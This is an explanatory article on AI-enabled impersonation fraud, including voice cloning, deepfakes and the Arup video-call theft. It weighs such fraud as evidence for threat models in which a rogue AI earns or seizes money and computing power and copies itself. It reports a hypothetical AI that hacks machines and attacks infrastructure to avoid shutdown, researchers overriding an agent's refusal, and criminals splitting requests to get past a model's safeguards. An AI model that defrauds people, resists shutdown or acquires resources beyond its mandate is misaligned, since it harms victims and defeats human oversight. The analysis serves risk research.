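# AI-enabled fraud and impersonation scams as evidence that AI could acquire resources on its own

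## How fraud bears on whether an AI could fund itself

AI-enabled fraud is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to cheat people or companies out of money. Much of it is impersonation fraud, in which the thief poses as a person or organization the victim trusts. The thief may use voice cloning, which uses a recording of someone's voice to produce new speech in that voice, or a deepfake, which is AI-made audio, video or an image that sounds or looks like a real person. Other frauds rely mostly on text. In business email compromise, messages that seem to come from an executive or a supplier trick a company into paying. In a romance-baiting scam, someone builds a relationship with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Some of these scams are run from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia, with many workers, some of them victims of trafficking.

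Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI worry about a rogue AI, meaning an AI agent that runs outside the control of any person or organisation. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A rogue AI would need money for machines to run on. According to one argument, if fraudsters can use AI to extract money and trust from strangers, then a rogue AI could do the same without human partners and so fund itself. This inference is hard to check because the frauds it rests on were mostly carried out by criminals, who had their own aims and did some of the work themselves.

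### Income, computing power, copies, survival

The worry that an AI could fund itself predates the current wave of scams. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, listed what an AI would have to do to keep itself going. They called this "autonomous replication and adaptation". The first item is "Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime". The agent then turns money or other resources into computing power, installs its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software around them on new systems, and changes its approach when a plan fails. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out escaping from the developer, because someone might leak or steal the weights and they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if that happened.

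Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, arrange similar abilities in successive stages. An agent becomes self-funding at the break-even condition, when its expected income covers the cost of running it. Whoever controls the server can still switch it off at that stage, however much money it has. To get past this, the agent has to rent more machines and start copies of itself on them. Its lineage survives if new copies come online faster than defenders remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). At the final stage, the agent also revises its own methods as platforms change their rules. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), copying and adaptation together would produce something like natural selection, with the copies that earn efficiently and evade detection crowding out the others.

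In at least one published scenario, an AI acquires computing power without needing money. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote four vignettes about "GPT-2030", an imagined successor to the language model GPT-4 that is superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion. For the vignettes, he also assumed it could plan as well as a human. In the first, a user tells the system to collect everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Collecting information becomes its overriding drive. To collect faster, it breaks into machines that hold graphics processors, the chips that large models run on, until it is running thousands of copies of itself. It then attacks power grids and communications to prevent a shutdown. Steinhardt estimated a 3 to 20 per cent chance that something like each vignette would be possible,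 which is a weaker claim than saying it would happen.

The system in that story steals its computing power directly, without earning money first. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into test machines and copy themselves onto them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what safety researchers should work on, lists persuasion and "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the abilities that could undermine human control. Resource acquisition is the general term for getting money, computing power, accounts or human help.

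A rogue AI that hacked well enough might not need money from fraud victims, which would make evidence from fraud irrelevant, but it might still want money to rent hardware. Steinhardt assumed that the biggest data centres were too well guarded to break into, and the systems engineers Steinhardt consulted expected a network of hijacked home computers to run a large model about a thousand times less efficiently than specialised chips would. Renting suitable hardware avoids both problems, provided the AI can pay and the seller will deal with it.

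### Eight steps from a stranger to a server

Between a stranger's savings and a running copy of the agent there are eight steps.

1. Find a target: someone with money who might part with it.
2. Make contact, which takes a working phone number, email address or social media account.
3. Win trust, in a single call or over several weeks.
4. Ask for payment, with a story that explains the hurry and the unfamiliar account.
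5. Receive the money. Banks and exchanges make identity checks (the "know your customer" checks) before they open an account, so criminals often use a money mule, a person whose account receives and passes on stolen money.
6. Launder it, so that nobody can easily connect the funds with the crime.
7. Buy computing power from a provider, which may make identity checks of its own.
8. Avoid being shut down once victims, banks and providers start looking.

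A thief is finished once the money is laundered. Criminals do rent servers and evade takedowns, but they do so to commit the fraud, and they spend the proceeds on whatever they like. Only a rogue AI would need to turn the proceeds into more copies of a language model, so even a complete record of past frauds would provide little evidence about that step.

### Why fraud looks like good evidence

Fraud cases involve real money and real victims, whereas most of what researchers know about dangerous abilities in AI comes from tests in artificial settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 such studies on the quality of their evidence. None earned the top grade for external validity, which is whether a finding would hold outside the experiment. Fraud provides evidence from outside experiments.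 In January 2024, for example, faked colleagues on a video call persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to pay thieves. Uuk and colleagues also note that persuasion and autonomous replication matter both to misuse by people and to loss of control over AI, so it is reasonable to look in the record of misuse for signs of abilities that a rogue AI would need.

Finding a target for fraud largely means reading what people have put online. Making contact, winning trust and asking for payment consist of writing and talking, which is what language models do, and one model can hold many conversations at once. Fraud also looks easier than honest work in one respect, because a fraudster doesn't have to deliver something the client will accept, as a freelancer does, and can fail with nearly everyone as long as the few successes cover the cost of the attempts.

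It has also become easier for software to receive the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) explains that anyone can obtain a cryptocurrency address with just a pair of cryptographic keys, and that the address carries no name. The money still has to be laundered, because anyone can look up the amounts and addresses of every transaction, but some services pool and shuffle funds to make them harder to trace.

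Together, these points make a respectable argument that an AI could fund itself. Models can plainly do several of the eight steps in some form, the step that used to require a bank can now be done another way, and victims do pay.

### What the people did

The objection to treating these scams as evidence that an AI could fund itself is that people chose the targets, ran the accounts and moved the money. In a phone scam that uses a clone of a grandson's voice, software produces the voice, but a person picks the family, finds a recording of the grandson, decides what he will say, and has an account ready for the transfer. Without that person, the software would produce a convincing voice but obtain no money.

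Stories about AI scams also tend to leave out much of what the person supplies. They focus on the fake voice, because it is new and frightening, and skip the more ordinary parts: the mule, the rented phone lines and the friend at the exchange. All eight steps have to work, or something has to replace the one that fails, so an agent that could persuade everyone it talked to would still earn nothing if it couldn't take a payment.

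Even where automation has gone furthest, people have kept some of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases in which criminals and state-backed groups misused Claude, the company's AI model. In most of the hacking operations it covers, AI carried out or directed the attack. In one theft, which reached the data of roughly 200 organisations through a single software supplier, AI agents did nearly all of the work. Humans still set the targets and reviewed the results. These break-ins also took place almost entirely on computers, whereas a scam depends on a person believing something and a payment going through.

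However, the fact that a person did a job does not show that a machine couldn't have done it. A gang may use people because it has cheap or captive labour. Even if a chatbot could manage the wallet, the gang may not let it, because the gang wants to end up with the money.

How much a fraud case shows about whether an AI could fund itself depends on who performed each step. If software carried out a step against real victims without human help, then software can do that step, at least under those conditions. If a person did it, the case shows little about whether the person was necessary, and evidence on that has to come from experiments or from agents running by themselves. A count of "AI scams" mixes the two, so even a large count is almost no evidence about what a rogue AI could do.

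The word "performed" also needs care, because the label "AI scam" covers both a model that drafts replies for a worker to paste into a chat and a model that does more by answering the victim itself. Steps from different cases also can't simply be added together. If software found the targets in one fraud and laundered the money in another, it doesn't follow that a single agent could do both and manage everything in between. In tests in 2023, Kinniment and colleagues saw agents carry out many individual steps but fail at the longer tasks those steps belonged to. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about what they can do today, but it shows why success at separate steps doesn't establish that an agent can complete the whole task.

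Fraud therefore has roughly the opposite weakness to a laboratory test. It shows how real people behaved but leaves the model's role unclear, whereas a test isolates what the model did without showing whether real people would behave the same way.

### Capability and propensity

Even if the record showed software doing all eight steps, it would leave open whether an AI would ever set out to do them. Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when left to act. Air and colleagues make this distinction for self-replication, separating whether a system seeks to copy itself from whether it would succeed if it tried, and they measure only the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the term "propensity" to both how often systems use their abilities to undermine control and why they do so.

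An early experiment shows how much an AI agent's ability to commit fraud can differ from its inclination to do so. One of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents was to obtain a student's login details with a phishing email, a message that tricks the recipient into giving away a password. (The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) The agents often refused. Because the researchers wanted to test ability regardless of inclination, a human overseer replaced the agent's statement that it could not complete the task with one that it would make a plan to do so. The agent usually carried on from there.

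Criminals who use a model for fraud decide to commit the fraud themselves, then get the model to help, disguising the purpose if they have to. Anthropic describes an operator who was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the work into smaller, innocent-looking pieces. The case is useful evidence about misuse, but it is very weak evidence of what the same model would do with a goal, a budget and nobody giving it orders, because the intention came from the operator throughout.

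The reasons to expect an AI to seek resources on its own come from theory and economic reasoning rather than from fraud cases. Uuk and colleagues describe the thesis that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to acquire resources because they help with almost any goal. No number of romance scams could confirm or refute this. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent that adjusts its behaviour to maximise revenue may discover that illegal work pays better and drift into it, even if its maker intended something harmless. They expect safety training to make this drift less likely but not to rule it out.

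An agent might also commit fraud without having drifted toward it. Qu and colleagues discuss people who might launch a self-funding agent for profit or as an experiment and then lose interest or disappear, and they accept that somebody could build such an agent for automated fraud from the start. Somebody who holds a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less. A person would then have supplied the inclination to commit fraud at the start, and whether the agent lasted would depend on its capability.

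## How voices and faces are copied, and how well people detect it

Turning a stranger's savings into a running copy of an AI agent takes eight steps, and a copied voice or face helps mainly with one, winning trust. Dozens of teams have studied this step in the laboratory, where it is easy to play people a clip and ask what they heard. They found that people are poor at spotting good fakes. It is harder to say how much that helps a thief, because a listening test is very different from a request for money.

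### From a recording to a voice

Copying a voice used to require a lot of recorded speech from that person. Early systems stitched together sounds from a database of one person's speech, so each new voice required a new database. Current systems separate the features of a particular speaker from those common to speech in general, which they learn in advance from large collections of other people's recordings.

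*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual process for copying a voice. It starts with a speaker encoder, a neural network trained to tell speakers apart. The encoder turns a recording into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that describes how the voice sounds, regardless of the words spoken. Two recordings of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Software usually checks this by computing the cosine of the angle between embeddings a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when the directions match exactly.

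A second network, the speech generator, takes the embedding and the text to be spoken. The embedding "conditions" the generator, meaning that it influences the sound throughout, so the same sentence comes out in a different voice if the embedding changes. The generator often produces a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, which a vocoder then converts into audio. Some newer systems instead split speech into a sequence of tokens, as language models do with text, and continue a recorded sample in the same voice.

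Voice-cloning systems can copy a new speaker without retraining, so a few seconds of clear audio can be enough. Cloning a voice is also cheap. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes robocalls in January 2024 that used President Biden's cloned voice to tell voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician made the audio for $150, using a service that costs as little as $5 a month. A political consultant and a phone company were also involved, and the calls reached an estimated tens of thousands of people.

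Voice clones fail in fairly predictable ways. A noisy or very short sample gives a poor embedding, and background sound can leak into the copy. Embeddings capture a voice's timbre better than its rhythm or emotion, and unusual accents are copied poorly. Sun and colleagues note that generators trained to minimise their average error tend to sound like an average speaker. In an experiment reported in *A barrier or a booster?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Mandarin-speaking adults recognised emotions less accurately and more slowly in AI voices than in human ones.

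Voice conversion is a related technique that starts from speech instead of text. A person talks, and software makes the speech sound like the target while keeping the words. Because conversion always needs a human speaker, an AI running a scam alone could not use it. It could still produce the voice by cloning, which needs only text that a language model can write. Some cloning systems now produce speech in real time or close to it.

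### Live faces and rendered ones

Face-swapping puts the face from one picture onto a person in a video. The method in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the video's expression, head position, gaze, lighting and background.

A forger who renders a fake video in advance has time to redo bad results. The software can also use the frames before and after the one it is working on, which keeps the face steady. On a live call, the software has to produce the picture almost at once, and the viewer sees any mistakes.

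Luo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a single consumer graphics card. One method, which processes whole frames over long stretches of video, ran at 1.8 frames a second with a delay of 45 seconds, too long for a conversation. A simpler method ran at 29 frames a second with a delay of 0.05 seconds, but it swaps each frame separately, which can make the face flicker. Their own method recomputes only the area around the face and uses only a few earlier frames. It ran at 21 frames a second and stayed stable for up to ten minutes, but its delay was 1.8 seconds, which most people would notice in a conversation.

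A rendered clip also can't respond if someone asks the person on screen to turn sideways. A live swap can, because it copies the movements of a human "driver", the person sitting in front of the camera, as Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. The picture may still break up when the head turns a long way, when a hand crosses the face, or along the edge where the new face meets the old head. In 108 sessions with six volunteers, some with their own faces and some with swapped ones, swapping typically added about a second to the time a requested gesture took. Firc and colleagues matched drivers and targets on gender and ethnic group because a mismatch in either is especially likely to spoil the swap.

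A live face-swap therefore changes how a person looks on a call, but that person still has to perform it. An AI agent working alone would have to generate the performance as well, which neither of these studies attempted. In a case like the Arup video call, it matters a good deal whether the thieves swapped the faces live or rendered them beforehand.

### Sounding like someone, and sounding human

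Whether a voice on the phone sounds human is a separate question from whether it sounds like the person the caller claims to be. Tang and Groh (2026) point out in *VIPBench* that a voice clone can be indistinguishable from a real recording and still not sound like its target. Conversely, a slightly mechanical clone may be easy to recognise as a particular person.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers, using two short recordings of each. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated.

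Tang and Groh asked only about identity, but on a much larger scale, with 124,876 judgments on the voices of 100 public figures. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked whether voices sounded human. They played 50 listeners 40 real voices and 40 clones of the same people, with each clone made from about four minutes of speech. They then repeated the test with 50 new listeners and added 40 generic AI voices that imitated nobody.

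| Study | Listeners | Answer counted | Clones | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | "same person" | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | "same person" | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | "real" | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | "human" | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices added | 50 | "human" | 70% | 72% |

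People also misjudge real voices, so a clone's score means little without the score for real recordings. In *VIPBench*, people answered "same" only ten percentage points less often for a clone than for a second genuine recording of the same speaker, and they answered "same" for 26 per cent of pairs from two different people. Scores for genuine pairs were much lower there than in the Barrington study, probably because the clips came from different interviews and podcasts. When both clips came from one recording, 91 per cent of answers were "same".

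Voice clones also score better on numerical measures of similarity than they do with human listeners. Tang and Groh found that when a clone's embedding was very close to the real speaker's, listeners said "same" less often than that closeness would predict for genuine recordings, so they evidently hear differences that the embeddings don't capture.

The two 2025 studies seem to disagree about how well listeners can tell whether a voice is human. Lavan and colleagues used a standard measure of discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices that a listener calls human, F is the same share for clones, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Listeners called 62 per cent of real voices and 58 per cent of clones human, which gives 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1. Zero means that listeners can't tell the two apart, and the result was not reliably different from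 zero. The same calculation on the averages from Barrington and colleagues gives about 0.7, which indicates a weak but real ability.

Differences in the recordings probably explain much of this. Lavan and colleagues used only sentences read aloud, and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real or cloned. The Barrington clips included unscripted speech, with its noises and hesitations. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent on scripted clips and 77 per cent on unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. These results suggest that a cloned voice is harder to detect in a short, scripted message with little extraneous noise.

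Listeners' answers also depend on the other voices in the test. In the Lavan study, listeners called 81 per cent of the real recordings human when the only artificial voices were generic ones, but a different group called only 62 per cent of the same recordings human when the artificial voices were clones. The researchers suggest that hearing convincing fakes makes people start to doubt real voices.

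In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of 16 scripted scam calls about bank fraud, tax, a lottery or a prize, half read by humans and half by AI. They were right 37.5 per cent of the time, with "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was about zero, which is equivalent to guessing. Listeners took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a human speaker, but the scripts included the same ones for both human and AI voices. That may be why these generic voices passed as human when those in the Lavan study mostly didn't. The study adds little on impersonation because it had only 22 listeners and used no cloned voices.

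Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports an accuracy of 62 per cent for audio, 57 per cent for video and 56 per cent overall, where guessing would give 50. I'd read its title with some caution because the interval for audio rests on only eight results and runs from 38 to 83 per cent, which is compatible with both guessing and fairly good detection.

 

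*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average for still pictures, 56.1 per cent over 36 studies, which was above chance. People did far better in some experiments. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), viewers of five-second videos scored 93 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. According to *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025), results vary with the quality of the fake and with how well viewers know the person. An average over good and bad fakes is therefore a poor guide to how well people detect good ones. The software has also kept improving since the Lavan listeners did their tests in October 2024.

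Training and other aids help people a little. In the experiments on training, AI assistance and similar aids that Diel and colleagues pooled, accuracy averaged 65 per cent. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

### A call from a grandson

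Most of these listeners were judging strangers, but in a family-emergency scam, the caller imitates a voice the victim knows, posing as a relative who needs money at once. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes this kind of call in *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*. The paper puts losses from fake-voice fraud in the millions of pounds, but doesn't separate family calls from those that imitate colleagues or celebrities.

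Suppose a woman gets a call late in the evening from a young man who sounds like her grandson. He says he has crashed a car, is at a police station on a borrowed phone, and needs money tonight. He begs her not to tell his mother.

The cloned voice sounds like the grandson, which removes one reason for doubt and probably makes his grandmother frightened for him before she has had time to think. In the story, the borrowed phone explains the strange number, and the crash explains why his voice isn't quite right. That helps the thief because emotion is one of the things clones reproduce badly. Because it is late, she may not be able to reach the real grandson, and the plea for secrecy discourages her from ringing his mother, who could quickly expose the scam. The urgency also keeps the call short, whereas Barrington and colleagues suggest that listeners draw the caller into a longer conversation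 with open-ended questions.

Before voice cloning existed, thieves ran the same scam with a muffled voice and much the same story. Cloning's contribution is therefore the difference in success rate between scams that use a cloned voice and those that use a muffled one, which none of the listening experiments measures.

It isn't obvious whether a grandmother would detect a cloned voice better or worse than the people in the experiments. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, had 47 people rate clones of their own voice and a friend's. People who knew the voice found the clone less trustworthy than the real recording, or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clone higher. Participants were judging character and didn't have to spot a fake, but the results fit the suggestion by Lavan and colleagues that a clone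 that fools strangers may not fool a close relative. But Sun and colleagues cite a large study in which older participants were easier to fool than younger ones. A grandmother listening to a crying voice on a bad line also has much less information to judge by than a volunteer with a clean recording.

### Why a detection rate is not a payment rate

In a typical experiment, about half the clips are fake, and the participants know that some of them are and have nothing to do but listen. Hardly anyone answers the phone at home expecting a cloned voice. Barrington and colleagues think people are more likely to be fooled when they pay less attention to the voice. If so, the laboratory results overstate how well people detect clones in real calls.

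Knowing exactly how many people accept a cloned voice isn't enough to predict how many will pay. In an invented example, thieves call 1,000 people, and 200 answer and keep listening. If 80 per cent of those accept the voice, and 5 per cent of those who accept it make a payment that arrives, the thieves collect 200 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 8 payments. With a worse clone that only 60 per cent accept, they collect 6. With the better clone but only 1 per cent completing a payment, they collect fewer than 2. The result can easily depend on things that listening tests don't measure, such as whether the victim has the money, rings someone to check, or has a bank that stops the transfer.

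The calculation also leaves out people who pay without being convinced. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people often went along with the caller even while voicing suspicion. Someone who is three-quarters sure that a call is fake would be scored as correct in a detection experiment, but may still send the money because they think there is a one-in-four chance that their grandson is in a police cell.

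## The Arup theft of January 2024

In January 2024, thieves posing as the chief financial officer of Arup, the British engineering firm, persuaded an employee in its Hong Kong office to send them HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Part of the deception took place in a video meeting where the employee was the only real person. Hong Kong police described the case in early February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

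How strongly the Arup theft supports the claim that AI can bring in large sums of money depends on what the software did, and early headlines were unreliable on that point. The case looks like strong evidence because the amount stolen was very large and the deepfake fooled someone who was already suspicious.

### From the first message to head office

The employee worked in the finance department. In mid-January he received a message, apparently from the finance chief in the UK, about a secret transaction, according to Harvey Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*. The employee suspected phishing. Chen and Magramo's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call* reports that police said he put his doubts aside after the video meeting because the other people there looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised.

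The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, has the fullest account of that meeting. The thieves called it an "encrypted trading meeting" and filled it with four to six supposed colleagues, including staff from the head office's finance department. The employee had to introduce himself briefly, then the "CFO" did most of the talking, told him where to send money and ended the call abruptly, without giving him a chance to ask anything. Police inspector Tyler Chan pointed out that subordinates are reluctant to interrupt their superiors, and that a boss who claims to be very busy gives them even less chance to ask for clarification.

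After the meeting, the thieves continued to send payment instructions by instant message. The false finance chief also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. Within about a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, averaging HK$13.3 million (about US$1.7 million) each. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted the head office in the UK.

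Published accounts differ slightly on the timeline. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, reports that the company began its own inquiries a week after the thieves first made contact. The Standard reports that the transfers took a week and that the call to head office came a week later. The Standard's timeline fits better with a first message in mid-January and a report to the police on 29 January, the date in an AFP story that Hong Kong Free Press carried.

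### What was on the screen

Baron Chan, the senior police officer who briefed reporters, told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. The Hong Kong government gave the same explanation in June in *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator. The police believed that the thieves had built the video call from public video clips and the finance chief's voice, and that there was "actually no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". Many reports described a "digitally recreated" finance chief giving orders on the call, which suggests a live impersonation, but the police never described it that way.

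The meeting was therefore almost certainly a recording. The police still held this view after five months of investigation, and it explains the odd way the meeting ran. A recording can leave a gap for someone to introduce himself, since the fake colleagues don't need to respond to anything specific. If the boss then talks without stopping and rushes off, nobody can ask him a question that the recording couldn't answer. Thieves used the same method in May 2024 on another multinational's employee in Hong Kong, playing altered footage of a finance chief in a meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes.

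It is less clear how much of the imagery AI produced. Chan's remark to RTHK is consistent with real footage given a new soundtrack, and the South China Morning Post's *Beware sophisticated deepfake scams* quotes him describing AI that imitated the targets' voices "reading from a script". But an Arup spokesperson told Prakash that the thieves used "fake voices and images", so the thieves probably altered the faces as well. They might have changed only the lips in real clips, or generated whole figures.

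Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. He said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that it took about 45 minutes and the result wasn't very convincing. His experiment shows that the tools had become easy to obtain, but it isn't evidence of what the thieves used.

The one-to-one video calls are harder to explain. Police said nobody interacted with the employee in the group meeting, but a fake finance chief who called staff individually would presumably have had to answer them. Police haven't said whether those calls used a live face-swap with a person behind it or were also short recordings.

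The simpler explanation of the Arup meeting, that the thieves played a recording, is the more worrying one for anyone concerned about a rogue AI. A recording needs no live performer, so an AI agent could in principle write the script, clone the voices, render the video and play it at the right moment, and by late 2026 none of those tasks looks especially hard. If the meeting was a recording, it shows that thieves can sometimes win enough trust to steal millions without a live conversation, though it provides no evidence that software could keep up a convincing conversation with a suspicious accountant.

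### Contradictions and gaps

Most of what the public knows comes from a few police remarks, which reporters retold in slightly different ways. The Hong Kong government says the first contact was a phishing email. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) mentions social media messages as well as an email. Accounts even differ on the employee's sex. Most reports use "he", but The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024) uses "she".

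A more important disagreement is over how many people in the meeting were faked. Police said that everyone else was, while the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* mentions only a cloned version of one senior manager. Both could be true if the manager did the talking and the others mostly sat silently, since silent participants would have been much easier to fake.

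It is also uncertain how many employees the thieves deceived. The government mentions one. The Standard reported that the thieves told other employees to attend the meeting, and in its longer account police said that some of the employee's colleagues were also deceived. If so, checking with a colleague might not have exposed the fraud.

News reports describe the source of the thieves' footage differently. RTHK reported that they based their deepfakes on real past online conferences, while AFP reported that they found video and audio on YouTube. Recordings of private meetings would imply an insider or a break-in. YouTube is the likelier source, because Arup says that nobody compromised its internal systems, and a public webinar would fit both reports.

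Neither the police nor Arup has released the recording, named the software, or explained how the thieves knew whom to approach. The names of the account holders and the route the money took afterwards are not public either. Arup declined to give details, citing the investigation, and said its financial stability was not affected.

Dezeen reported that no one had been arrested by May 2024, and the case was still open in late 2025 with no new information about the attackers, according to the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*. Chen and Magramo mention six arrests, but these seem to belong to a separate investigation into stolen identity cards, which police described at the same briefing. The statements from Arup and the Hong Kong government do not mention any recovered money. Even large sums can be recovered, however. The Singapore Police Force's *USD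 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise Scam* (2026) describes how its officers, a bank and the Cambodian police recovered the full amount in that case.

### Who did each step

Set against the eight steps from a stranger to a server, the public record of the Arup theft is thin.

| Step | What is known | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | The thieves reached an employee who could make large payments | Unknown |
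| Make contact | An email, and perhaps other messages, in the finance chief's name | Unknown |
| Win trust | A recorded group meeting, plus messages, emails and one-to-one video calls | AI made the voices and probably the images; the rest is unknown |
| Ask for payment | Instructions in the meeting, then by instant message | AI-made voice in the meeting; unknown afterwards |
| Receive the money | Five bank accounts in Hong Kong | Unknown |
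| Launder it | Nothing published | Unknown |
| Buy computing power | No sign that anyone tried | Not part of the known crime |
| Avoid being shut down | No reported arrests by late 2025 | Unknown |

"Unknown" means that no published evidence shows who or what carried out a step, but people are by far the most likely answer for most of these steps. The police refer throughout to fraudsters, and METR had found in tests a few months earlier that AI agents were bad at long tasks. The written messages are the most doubtful entry, because a thief in January 2024 could easily have had a chatbot draft an email in a finance chief's style, or could have written it without help.

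AI might also have been used to open the five bank accounts that received Arup's money. In the separate stolen-card investigation, police said that eight lost Hong Kong identity cards had been used for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and that deepfakes had tricked facial-recognition software at least 20 times. The police didn't connect that case to the Arup accounts, but it means we can't assume that people opened them without AI.

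A more recent case shows much more clearly who does what. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of stealing about $129 million by impersonating executives and lawyers (Associated Press, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, ABC News, 2026). According to the indictment, the men emailed a company's accounting staff in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. They then phoned or video-called, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. Finally, they referred the employee to a supposed lawyer, who explained where to wire the money.

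The prosecutors allege that one of the men, Jacob Soall, played most of the British lawyers, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which gives the total in Australian dollars, reports that another defendant, Sharon Hazan, allegedly boasted of laundering money since 1994, including over US$400 million in the last three years. The payments went to bank accounts in at least seven countries, and the group converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency. If the allegations are true, the group used AI to impersonate the executive but relied on a person to play the lawyer and an experienced launderer to handle the money.

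No court has yet tested these accusations. The two reports don't list Arup among the victims or connect these men to the Hong Kong theft. But the scheme began in 2024 and opened in much the same way, so it is the best available guide to how the unknown half of the Arup case might have worked.

### Where the size of the loss came from

Thieves were stealing sums this large from companies before deepfakes were useful to them. In 2015 the network equipment maker Ubiquiti disclosed a loss of $46.7 million, nearly twice what Arup lost. The thieves had faked messages from executives, according to Krebs on Security (2015). In a filing quoted by Fortune (2015), the company attributed the loss to "employee impersonation and fraudulent requests" aimed at its finance department. This money also left from Hong Kong, where a Ubiquiti subsidiary held it.

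In 2019 Toyota Boshoku, a Japanese maker of car parts, announced that false payment instructions had cost a European subsidiary up to about 4 billion yen, then roughly $37 million. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook between 2013 and 2015, according to the US prosecutors who charged him. He registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer that did business with both firms, then used forged invoices and contracts to bill them. The employees who received his emails regularly paid that manufacturer millions of dollars, so another large bill looked normal.

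Fake meetings don't reliably bring in large sums. The Hong Kong employee who sat through the 30-minute meeting in May 2024 sent nearly HK$4 million, about a fiftieth of what Arup lost. In March 2025 a victim in Singapore paid US$499,000 into a mule account after a Zoom call with a fake chief executive (Singapore Police Force, 2025). He became suspicious when the thieves asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered what he had paid.

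The employee could send very large payments, and he kept sending them for a week before he checked with anyone the thieves were not impersonating. That explains the size of the Arup loss better than the deepfake does. The fraud ended once he contacted head office. If he had done so before the first transfer, he would probably have saved the entire HK$200 million, and if he had done so just after it, he would have saved most of the money.

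Arup hasn't published its payment rules, so a second person may have had to approve the transfers and been deceived as well. Seniority doesn't necessarily protect against such fraud either. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (October 2026) reported that a chief executive had authorised a $36.3 million transfer after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman, and that the fraud emerged only after he checked the supposed acquisition.

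The deepfake may have been worth the full US$25.6 million to the Arup thieves. The employee had recognised the first message as probable phishing, and without the meeting he might well have deleted it. The fake colleagues removed one person's doubt at the point where the theft would otherwise have failed, whereas Ubiquiti's staff evidently needed less convincing.

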